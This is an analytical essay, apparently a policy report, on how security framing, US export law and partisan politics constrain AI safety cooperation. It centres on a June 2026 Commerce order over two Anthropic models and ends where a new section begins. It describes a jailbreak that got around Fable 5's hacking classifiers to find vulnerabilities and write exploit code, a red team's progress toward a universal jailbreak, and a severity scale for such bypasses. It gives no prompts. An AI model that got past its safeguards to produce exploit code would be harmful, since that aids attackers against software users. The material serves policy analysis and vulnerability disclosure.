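# How national security framing and political polarisation limit AI safety cooperation between companies and between countries

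## Safety cooperation and the rules and politics that can limit it

Safety cooperation is the exchange of information, access, tests or commitments between organisations to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. For example, AI companies and the governments that oversee them may tell one another that a certain prompt defeats a model's safeguards, that a new model can write working attack code, or that a common test misses a dangerous skill. This cooperation has always faced a commercial obstacle, because the frontier laboratories (the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models) sell competing products. It now also faces legal and political obstacles. Governments have begun to treat frontier AI as a national security asset, which means that export and sanctions law can limit what a company may tell a foreigner. AI has also become a subject of open political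 conflict, so working with a particular company or country can be politically damaging at home.

### Five kinds of exchange

What a party gives up depends on what it shares. From the least sensitive kind to the most:

1. Published research. The author gives up a head start, since any competitor may use the method, and some safety methods also make for a better product. Readers give up nothing.
2. Shared test methods. A developer that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities reveals what it worries about, and others may train their models to pass. Those who adopt a common test lose the freedom to pick one that flatters them.
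3. Reports of jailbreaks and incidents. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. Whoever reports one describes a hole that may still be open, and hands critics, customers and courts a record of failure. The recipient takes on a duty of confidence, and can no longer plead ignorance if its own model has the same flaw.
4. Access to unreleased models. The developer lets outsiders handle a product before it goes on sale, with some risk of leaks or theft. Testers usually accept limits on what they may publish. A government tester may also betray, by the questions it asks, what it knows about weapons.
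5. Agreements on release or pace. Each party gives up income and the freedom to decide alone, and has to trust the others or find a way to check on them. States may fear losing a military advantage, while competing companies may run into antitrust law.

The order is rough, and jailbreak reports fit it badly. A report of an unrepaired jailbreak is useful to the few people who can fix the flaw and dangerous in the hands of almost everyone else, so it has to be shared quickly and within a small group. Published papers are more useful the more people read them, and export law restricts them far less than it restricts jailbreak reports.

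### Securitisation, politicisation and polarisation

The term securitisation comes from international relations. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde treat security as something people do with words. A speaker tells an audience that a threat endangers the survival of something the audience values, and on that ground asks for a measure that ordinary political procedure would not allow. The issue becomes a matter of security if the audience accepts the claim; otherwise the speaker has made only a "securitising move". An analyst therefore looks for who makes the claim, to which audience, about what threat, and which exceptional measure follows.

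In 2025, the AI safety advocate Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. As the policy writer Leicht describes it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, the paper proposes that great powers deter one another from building destabilising superintelligent systems by threatening to sabotage the projects. This was a securitising move because it presented a rival's superintelligence to the policy world as a threat that called for a measure outside ordinary procedures. Leicht saw little sign at the time that Washington had accepted it.

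Politicisation is milder, making an issue a matter of open dispute among the public and in government, within ordinary procedure. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the moratorium's supporters warned the United States would lose an arms race to China without it. But the moratorium was a clause in a bill, which opponents could criticise and vote against, and Congress did not enact it.

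Polarisation is the sorting of positions into opposed political camps, and the US parties are partly polarised on AI. According to Abiri, both put innovation first and want to keep China from dominating AI, but Republicans warn of regulatory overreach while Democrats hold that well-designed guardrails help American leadership. The parties are divided over safety rules much more than over the rivalry with China, so anyone who wants support from both has a reason to talk about security rather than safety.

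Using securitisation theory here invites an obvious objection. Buzan and his co-authors deliberately set aside whether a threat is real, but a model that can find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them is dangerous whatever anyone calls it. The response may also rely on ordinary law. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes how the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. The department used a licensing letter under export rules that had existed for decades.

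The objection is right about the threat but weaker on the law, because a good deal counts as "ordinary" in export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the branch of the Commerce Department that administers the controls, works under a 2018 statute. Another law firm, Kelley Drye, notes in *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) that this statute exempts BIS rules from the usual public notice, comment period and delay before they take effect. BIS can even tell a single company orally that certain foreign-made goods have come under the controls, provided that written notice follows within two working days. A measure can therefore be lawful and routine and still skip the public debate that other regulation has to go through. Critics of the 1998 framework, including Didier Bigo, have long held that security policy works mainly through such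 routines and only occasionally through dramatic speeches. That seems the better description for AI. The 1998 framework is useful for examining how an issue leaves open debate, but judging whether the threat justified the measure requires separate evidence.

### Two claims about security language

Leicht argues that forecasts of securitisation can bring it about. He uses the word more loosely than Buzan and his co-authors do, for a spectrum from the Manhattan Project to computers and the internet. AI moves along this spectrum whenever decisions about it pass from civilian and commercial circles to the national security apparatus. Several groups gain by calling this move inevitable. Leading developers could use their closeness to government to keep out newcomers, and firms that work across defence and AI want contracts. Safety advocates find little Republican support for regulating AI as a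 commercial technology and hope for more interest in making it reliable as a strategic one. Other people hear the confident forecasts and reframe their proposals in security terms so that they will still be heard. Funding and draft policies follow, and the government ends up with a security policy ready to use that nobody has properly debated.

He lists five drawbacks. Secrecy lets a government dismiss outside experts and the public as ignorant of the real capabilities. The shift is hard to reverse, and it raises the risk of conflict and unequal access to AI. It could also damage a successful American industry, and military competition could push developers to cut corners on safety.

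Leicht's argument is hard to test because a self-fulfilling forecast and a correct one look alike afterwards. He concedes that he may be wrong, and that some level of capability would make intervention close to necessary. His evidence for calm in early 2025 included the absence of large defence contracts and the fact that the president used civilian terms to present Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI. That evidence is now out of date, but so are the models he was considering. The June 2026 order concerned a way round safeguards that exposed a specific ability to attack software, which explains the order better than three years of essays about superintelligence do. To show that rhetoric caused restrictions, one would want a restriction with no new capability behind it, or a comparison of two countries with similar models but different rhetoric, and Leicht's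 essay offers neither.

The AI Diffusion Rule is evidence against a strong version of Leicht's claim. Commerce issued the rule in January 2025. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), it required licences for exports of advanced chips and of the model weights of the most advanced systems. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. Before companies had to comply, the department told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The government gave up enforcing this control even though security arguments were prominent that spring. But after a later GAO ruling, the law firm Pillsbury warned that the rule remained codified and legally in effect, and that exporters faced a five-year limitation period if the government changed its mind. This supports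 Leicht's point that such controls are hard to undo.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a state should drop safety oversight because speed does more for its security than oversight could. The belief depends on three premises: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation badly slows developers, and that racing ahead makes the country safer. Abiri rejects all three. He disputes the first by citing a performance gap between US and Chinese systems that shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months.

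His narrower claim, that security language blocks regulation, matters more for cooperation. Once officials equate leadership in AI with national survival, he writes, leniency becomes "the only patriotic option". When the White House asked for comments on its AI plans in 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state laws could undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

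These quotations prove that companies use the argument, but not that it works. The same companies had commercial reasons to oppose state rules, as Abiri says, and might have won or lost without mentioning China. The moratorium failed even though its supporters made the argument in its purest form. His Chinese example is also mixed, because China's July 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a blanket requirement for advance licensing but kept algorithm filings, security assessments and strict control of content. And in June 2026, security reasoning led to a restriction so abrupt that Anthropic, which could not block only foreign users at short notice, switched the two models off for everyone.

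Framing AI as a national security issue tends to weaken companies' general duties at home, such as compulsory tests or incident reports, and to strengthen controls on what crosses the border. This can reduce safety cooperation because companies face fewer rules that require them to disclose a problem and more rules that penalise them for disclosing it to someone not authorised to know.

### How export law reaches information

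The main American export controls are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Under *Part 734*, everything in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere in the world is "subject to the EAR" unless an exclusion applies. An item subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a licence from BIS to be exported. That depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A control list names the sensitive items. The rest are classed as EAR99 and usually need no licence unless the destination, recipient or purpose is restricted.

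Under US law, showing controlled source code or explaining controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States, so a laboratory with international staff can export technology by sharing it internally.

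Export restrictions depend on the recipient as well as the country. Exporters need a licence to send controlled items to foreign organisations on the Entity List, which, according to Kelley Drye's summary, are listed on suspicion of illegal activity or of threatening national security. In September 2025 the Bureau extended the restrictions to foreign firms at least half owned by listed parties. Stakes are added together, so a firm with two listed owners holding 30 and 20 per cent is covered. The Bureau then suspended the extension, at present until 10 January 2027. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* connects that date with the US–China trade truce. Whether a laboratory may write freely to a given Chinese company can therefore depend on the state of a tariff negotiation.

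Two exclusions protect science. The first covers published information, meaning unclassified technology or software that the public can get and freely pass on. Information on open websites, in libraries or at open conferences qualifies. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that its author sends to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, as long as the author intends it to become public if accepted.

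Fundamental research has its own exclusion from the EAR. The term means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. BIS's older guidance, *Deemed Exports FAQs*, explains that work intended for publication counts even if no journal accepts it. A sponsor may review a paper before publication to keep its own trade secrets out, but once a company decides to withhold a result, that result becomes subject to the EAR. The exclusion also does not cover controlled technology supplied as an input to the research.

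US export rules also have a narrower exception for standards work, which allows EAR99 technology and a few other kinds to be shared with foreign participants who are drafting a standard they intend to publish. Shared methods for testing models could be exchanged under this exception.

### One researcher, three ways to share

Suppose a researcher at an American laboratory has found a way to make models resist a whole family of jailbreaks, and a colleague at a university in Shanghai wants to use it.

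If a researcher publishes a safety method, the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not apply to it. If she intends to publish, she can also send the draft beforehand to another researcher who is a co-author, a reviewer or someone doing fundamental research. His nationality and whether his university is on the Entity List make no difference, because the draft is not subject to the regulations.

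If her employer decides that the details would help attackers and tells her to keep them confidential, the same email becomes an export of technology subject to the EAR. She may still need no licence, since a method for training a model to refuse requests could well be EAR99. But the laboratory has to classify the method under the EAR, check the destination and look up the university, and getting the answer wrong violates federal law. It has to do the same before she explains the method to a Chinese citizen at the next desk. Sending or storing an unclassified file with end-to-end encryption need not count as an export, but if she passes on the key knowing that it will reveal controlled technology, she needs the same authorisation as for the technology itself.

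The export-control risk is greater when a laboratory shares model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of the most advanced models on the export control list, and although the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the rule, the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it. Commerce can also require an individual company to get a licence by sending it a letter. But if the laboratory posted the weights for anyone to download, the exclusion for published technology, as worded, would take them outside the Export Administration Regulations.

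The regulations therefore burden a private message to one foreigner more than disclosure to everybody. A confidential channel to a foreign organisation is just what an adversary would want, whereas information that anyone can read gives no one an advantage, and controls on open publication would meet strong objections in a country that protects free speech. The arrangement does little harm to most science, but it discourages the responsible way to report an unrepaired jailbreak, which is to tell a few people privately, some of whom will be foreign. It is hard to measure how much cooperation this prevents. Where no licence turns out to be necessary, the rules still cause delay, take up lawyers' time and deter people from sending some messages at all.

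### Four questions for each case

Restrictions of this kind are easy to confuse with one another and with ordinary business secrecy. Four questions help to tell them apart: what information was restricted, who lost access to it, what cut them off (a statute, a letter from an official, a contract or an organisation's own caution), and whether commercial rivalry explains the outcome just as well as security or politics. The last question is usually the hardest to answer, because a company that cites the law may be withholding information it never wanted to share.

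A dispute at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI research meeting, shows how sanctions and politics can limit the exchange of even ordinary research for publication, the least sensitive kind. In March 2026 the organisers announced that they would refuse papers from researchers at any entity under US sanctions, as Baptista reported for Reuters. Those affected included researchers at Chinese institutions. The China Association for Science and Technology started a boycott and, according to Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, accused the conference of politicising academic affairs.

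The rule proved to be a mistake. Within four days of the first alarm, the organisers withdrew it and apologised, and NeurIPS blamed a miscommunication with its legal team. Some restriction does apply, because Treasury sanctions, which are separate from the EAR, forbid providing services, including peer review and publishing, to people and bodies on the list of Specially Designated Nationals. The corrected policy, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only those parties and their affiliates. Commercial rivalry explains very little here, as a conference has no model to sell. NeurIPS, afraid of breaking the law, had applied it to far more people than the law required. Despite the correction, The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) found that the Chinese association still would not count papers accepted at the 2026 conference when assessing its scientists' work.

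## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the frontier laboratory that makes the Claude models, to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. This exclusion was deliberate, whereas the NeurIPS organisers had excluded Chinese researchers by mistake and changed course within days. Officials acted after hearing that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, so the order is relevant to what a company risks when someone reports a flaw in its model.

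### From launch to recall and back

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes its main provision as a voluntary scheme under which developers offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Security officials had 60 days to design a classified test to decide which models the scheme covered. The order ruled out compulsory licensing. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks had secured that limit because he thought licensing would let the biggest laboratories capture their regulator.

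Anthropic released the two models a week later, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The public got Fable 5, which came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) and several private organisations helped Anthropic test these safeguards for thousands of hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, none of the testers found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

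The Amazon researchers found only that, with the right prompting, Fable 5 identified a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government at first referred only to a trusted partner, which Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* identified as Amazon. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) repeats reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the Treasury Secretary, but that claim is third-hand.

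Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, with criminal and civil penalties for disobedience, according to Bloomberg, which saw a copy (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. Its older models stayed available.

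Accounts differ on whether the government asked Anthropic to hold back the release before issuing the order. An official told Axios that the administration had asked the company to pause it, without success. But according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its launch. The accounts could both be true if one office approved the model and another objected, but neither source is named.

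More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that weekend asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent him twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority. On 26 June he allowed more than 100 US institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to have Mythos 5 without a licence, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

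In return, Anthropic committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for releasing present and future models, and report malicious activity. Its own announcement specified that it would give government testers early access to new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, provide computing power to government researchers, and join a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the executive order had created. Anthropic presents the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell how much of it was a concession.

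Lutnick kept the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for that decision, and the law firm Spencer Fane points out that Anthropic has no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm had represented a customer that sued over the order, so it had an interest in stressing the uncertainty, but the sentence it quotes from Lutnick's letter is as open-ended as the firm claims.

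### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

The government's case rests on the underlying model's hacking ability. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards added. If the safeguards fail, any subscriber has an exceptional hacking tool, and Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would be among the users. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own systems. This is a reasonable argument for a short delay, since defenders can use the time to repair their software.

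Semafor had earlier reported that US officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos, the stronger model, to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern is unrelated to jailbreaks and may explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, although Amazon's finding was about Fable 5's safeguards.

Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it.

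Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It ran the task in the Amazon report on other models, and several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could match Fable 5 on the single piece of exploit code. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic argued that if recalling a model over such a finding became the standard, no laboratory could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry can be bypassed by some narrow jailbreak.

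The comparison with other models is the strongest part of this reply. If a foreign intelligence service could get the same code from Kimi, keeping Fable 5 from Canadians achieved little. But the evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests, which cover only what the Amazon researchers extracted, not how much further a determined attacker could have taken the technique.

Anthropic's description of the finding also changed. On 12 June the company said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and did not mention exploit code. On 30 June it disclosed the exploit but still called the work routine and defensive. Anthropic later listed exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop. Eight other models can write the demonstration exploit, so it may well be harmless, but it is the kind of output the safeguards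 were intended to block.

By the end of June Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also reported that CAISI (the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts rated the old safeguards more highly than the order implied. However, this account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, and the government has not published the evidence on which Lutnick acted.

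### The legal basis

Lawyers call a private licensing letter of this kind an is-informed letter. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to American sellers of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters usually concern particular customers in China whom the department suspects of weapons work, and a public rule often follows. They are well suited to stopping a shipment because they are quick and do not warn the suspected customer. Commerce had never before used one to put a product off limits to all foreigners.

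The letter rested on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises Commerce to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had not used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets the department require a licence for any item subject to the regulations when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert it to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

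To get from these provisions to the order, Commerce had to assume three things:

1. An AI model is an item that the regulations cover.
2. Letting someone use the model over the internet counts as exporting it.
3. A risk of diversion to a few countries justifies a licence requirement for foreigners from all of them.

Lawyers found each assumption new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) bases its analysis of whether a model is a controlled item on the regulations' definition of "technology". They define it as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, as a blueprint is required to build an engine. Lutnick did not name the other item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was supposedly required. The definition does list "models" as one form of such information, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and plainly did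 not mean AI models.

The assumption about remote access is the weakest of the three. Someone who uses Fable 5 types a request and gets an answer back, while the model stays on a server. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce concluded that using ordinary cloud software in this way is not an export as long as the user receives no source code or technology. Those opinions were still on the department's website when Lutnick signed his letter. A department can reinterpret a rule, but companies had relied on the opinions for years, and a private letter to one of them is a poor way to announce the change.

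The Remote Access Security Act, a bill still pending in Congress at the end of June 2026, would give the Commerce Department the power to regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown infers that its sponsors thought the department lacked this power. The inference is fair, and the bill is some further evidence that the department lacks it. But courts tend to give little weight to an unpassed bill when they interpret an older law, because legislators sometimes propose to spell out a power that already exists.

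The order's worldwide scope is more defensible than it looks, although Mayer Brown found no precedent for requiring licences for every foreign person under a provision about military intelligence in a few countries. Internet accounts are easy to share or resell, and Anthropic admitted that it could not tell its users' nationalities, so it could not have enforced a ban limited to Chinese and Russian users. The ban Lutnick chose also required checking nationality, which is why it became a shutdown for Americans too.

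The four members of Congress asked whether the Commerce Department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that section 4817(b)(2)(B) requires before it controls an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

The AI Diffusion Rule was narrower, since it controlled the weights of advanced models but not access to the models. Controlling weights is easier to justify, because a developer can never take them back or stop the new holder from removing the safeguards. With remote access, the developer can watch for misuse and close the user's account. Anthropic was keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect such misuse. The Diffusion Rule was also public and applied to every company whose model met its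 terms. When Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, it complained of "burdensome new regulatory requirements". Thirteen months later, it imposed a broader control on a single company.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a California company that builds software for litigation lawyers, sued the government in Washington over the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion used Fable 5 and that its developers included Canadians working from Canada. The company asked the court to throw out the order, arguing that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* that he was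 worried about the precedent: "Who's to say they can't do this any other time against another company?"

*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order. No judge had ruled on whether Commerce can treat remote access to a model as an export. The department can therefore claim this power again, and a company that receives such a letter has to decide within hours whether to risk prosecution by testing that claim.

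Commerce has a more orderly option. Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish a control with technical thresholds, using the export list's holding category for newly identified technologies. This would take longer and show adversaries where the government thinks the danger begins, but developers could work out in advance whether their next model would need a licence.

### Who could have reproduced the jailbreak?

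Fixing a jailbreak usually involves running it again. Suppose that in mid-June three people wanted to test the Amazon researchers' prompts on Fable 5: a British engineer without US permanent residence who worked at Anthropic in San Francisco, a UK AISI tester in London, and an engineer at a rival American laboratory.

The British engineer needed a licence even though she worked for the company that had built the model. According to the wording Semafor quotes, the exemption of 26 June let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but did not cover Fable 5. So for the last four days of the order, she still could not work with Fable 5, whose safeguards needed repair.

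The London tester also needed a licence, even if he was American, because the order covered exports to any place outside the United States as well as foreigners inside it. UK AISI was evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web. It had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so the order cut off one of the few outside teams that already knew those safeguards well.

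The order's effect on the rival's engineer depended on her status. If she was a US citizen working in the United States, the order did not stop Anthropic from giving her access. Anthropic could not check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users in an evening, but it could have checked hers. A foreign colleague would have needed a licence. The position of permanent residents was less certain, because the EAR do not count them as foreign persons but Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national". A cautious lawyer might have denied them access until Commerce clarified the point.

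The licence requirement, as quoted from the letter, applied to the two models, so it would not have covered a description of a prompt. The ordinary export rules still governed what Anthropic told a foreigner in confidence, but they would probably have let it telephone UK AISI and explain how the jailbreak worked. Sharing transcripts would have been riskier. Mayer Brown thinks the order may have aimed at the models' offensive output rather than at AI models in general. On that reading, sending a foreign tester the exploit code that Fable 5 had written would hand over what Commerce wanted to withhold. An American who typed in the tester's prompts and read back the answers would in effect be giving the tester remote access.

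The order allowed people to describe the problem but stopped many of them from checking it. UK AISI could have confirmed that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities by trying the same prompts on Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available, but it could not have confirmed that Anthropic's new classifier worked.

### Willingness to report flaws

The order may make companies less willing to disclose jailbreaks. After a jailbreak report reached officials, Anthropic's best product was off the market worldwide within days of its launch. Any developer that finds a similar flaw in its own model has a reason to fix it quietly and to avoid written descriptions that could reach the government. Companies that find flaws in other developers' models have different incentives. Amazon lost little directly by reporting, though it sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, and a less friendly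 company might see a report to the government as an easy way to damage a rival.

Amazon was a Glasswing partner, helped Anthropic and the government review the finding, and then joined Anthropic in drafting a common standard for jailbreaks, so commercial rivalry does not explain its conduct very well. But the next such finding may come from a direct competitor, and the recipient of the report will have to wonder about the motive.

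Foreign testers have their own reason for caution. News Anyway relays a claim that officials were also concerned by a public remark from the head of UK AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. The remark, made four days before the order, reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The claim is poorly sourced, and Anthropic wrote at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. If the claim is true, though, the institute's openness about its progress contributed to its loss of access to the model.

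There is no evidence that anyone has reported less. Finding it would require comparing the number and severity of reports before and after June 2026, and companies do not routinely publish those figures. What they have published suggests more reporting, at least to the US government. Anthropic promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, set up a team to monitor its reporting channels around the clock and opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform through which outside researchers submit security flaws. It made these commitments while Commerce still controlled its products or had only just lifted the controls, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do voluntarily. They also involve only one company and one government, and do not restore the confidence of foreign institutes or competitors.

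Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way of saying how bad a jailbreak was. Software security has one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which lets a vendor and a government agency discuss a flaw as, say, critical or minor. After the order Anthropic began drafting an equivalent with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and Anthropic has published an early version called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

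- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
- breadth, or how many kinds of target or attack it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think it is too low, but they cannot lower it.

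On Anthropic's test results, the Amazon jailbreak would be a CJS-0, and a government that accepted the scale would have had no reason to recall anything. That result is convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale. Letting capability gain end the scoring is also open to a technical objection. If a researcher tries a new bypass only on easy targets, it will score zero even if it would have worked on hard ones. For discoverability, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero. A flaw reported privately therefore looks less severe than one posted online, which is sensible and may also make a panicked response less likely.

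### Access by arrangement

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the government's request and postponed the full launch. OpenAI called this a short-term step that should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not "optimal".

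Anthropic had been in open conflict with the administration since the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and some observers saw the export order as further punishment. The government's request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 suggests that officials were worried about strong cyber capability in general. However, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic was threatened with prosecution three days after its own. Politics may have affected how harshly the government acted, even if it acted for security reasons.

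While the order was still in force, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published an analysis of where this could lead. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* accepts that the most capable models deserve some security attention and that releasing them in stages can be sensible. But it objects that a few people now decide who gets access, using criteria that outsiders cannot see, and it predicts fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

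Fragmentation means each laboratory and each government sets its own terms, so outside testers never know what access to expect. The executive order relies on a classified threshold, whereas the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office published powers to demand information and evaluate models. The events of June fit the prediction well. Within three weeks, access to leading American models depended variously on a voluntary scheme, a licence, an annex to a private letter and an informal request. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality, which would add another set of terms.

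RUSI considers capture the most serious risk, by which it means governments gaining control over companies rather than the reverse. It argues that a laboratory negotiating alone has little power to refuse, especially if it also wants government contracts. Anthropic's settlement is a fair example, because the company changed its product and made promises about future models while its competitors had no such obligation. It is less clear whether Anthropic gave up anything it wanted to keep, since it had long said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent law, and it used its 30 June announcement to ask for binding rules on the whole industry. RUSI proposes published standards for access, which would give companies a common position to defend. It concedes that standards bodies are slow and suggests starting with an agreement on minimum disclosure and basic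 vocabulary.

Loss of access is the order's most far-reaching effect outside the United States. RUSI expects countries that cannot rely on American models to build their own or adopt freely downloadable Chinese ones. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch" and used it to argue for European independence in AI. But the European plans RUSI mentions, and Singapore's decision to build on the Chinese model family Qwen, are part of a trend that the June order alone could not have started. The damage to joint testing is easier to trace to the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of allies who had been using the models. The exemption of 26 June covered American institutions and did not restore those capabilities. An institute such as UK AISI can spend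 weeks learning how a model's safeguards behave, and it now has to plan that work knowing that a letter to the developer can end it in an evening.

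## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the partisan conflict over AI safety

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began as a contract disagreement over two military uses of Claude that Anthropic refused to allow. In late February 2026, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and the Pentagon moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label usually associated with hostile or compromised suppliers. Anthropic was already suing the government when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that June.

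### The two limits

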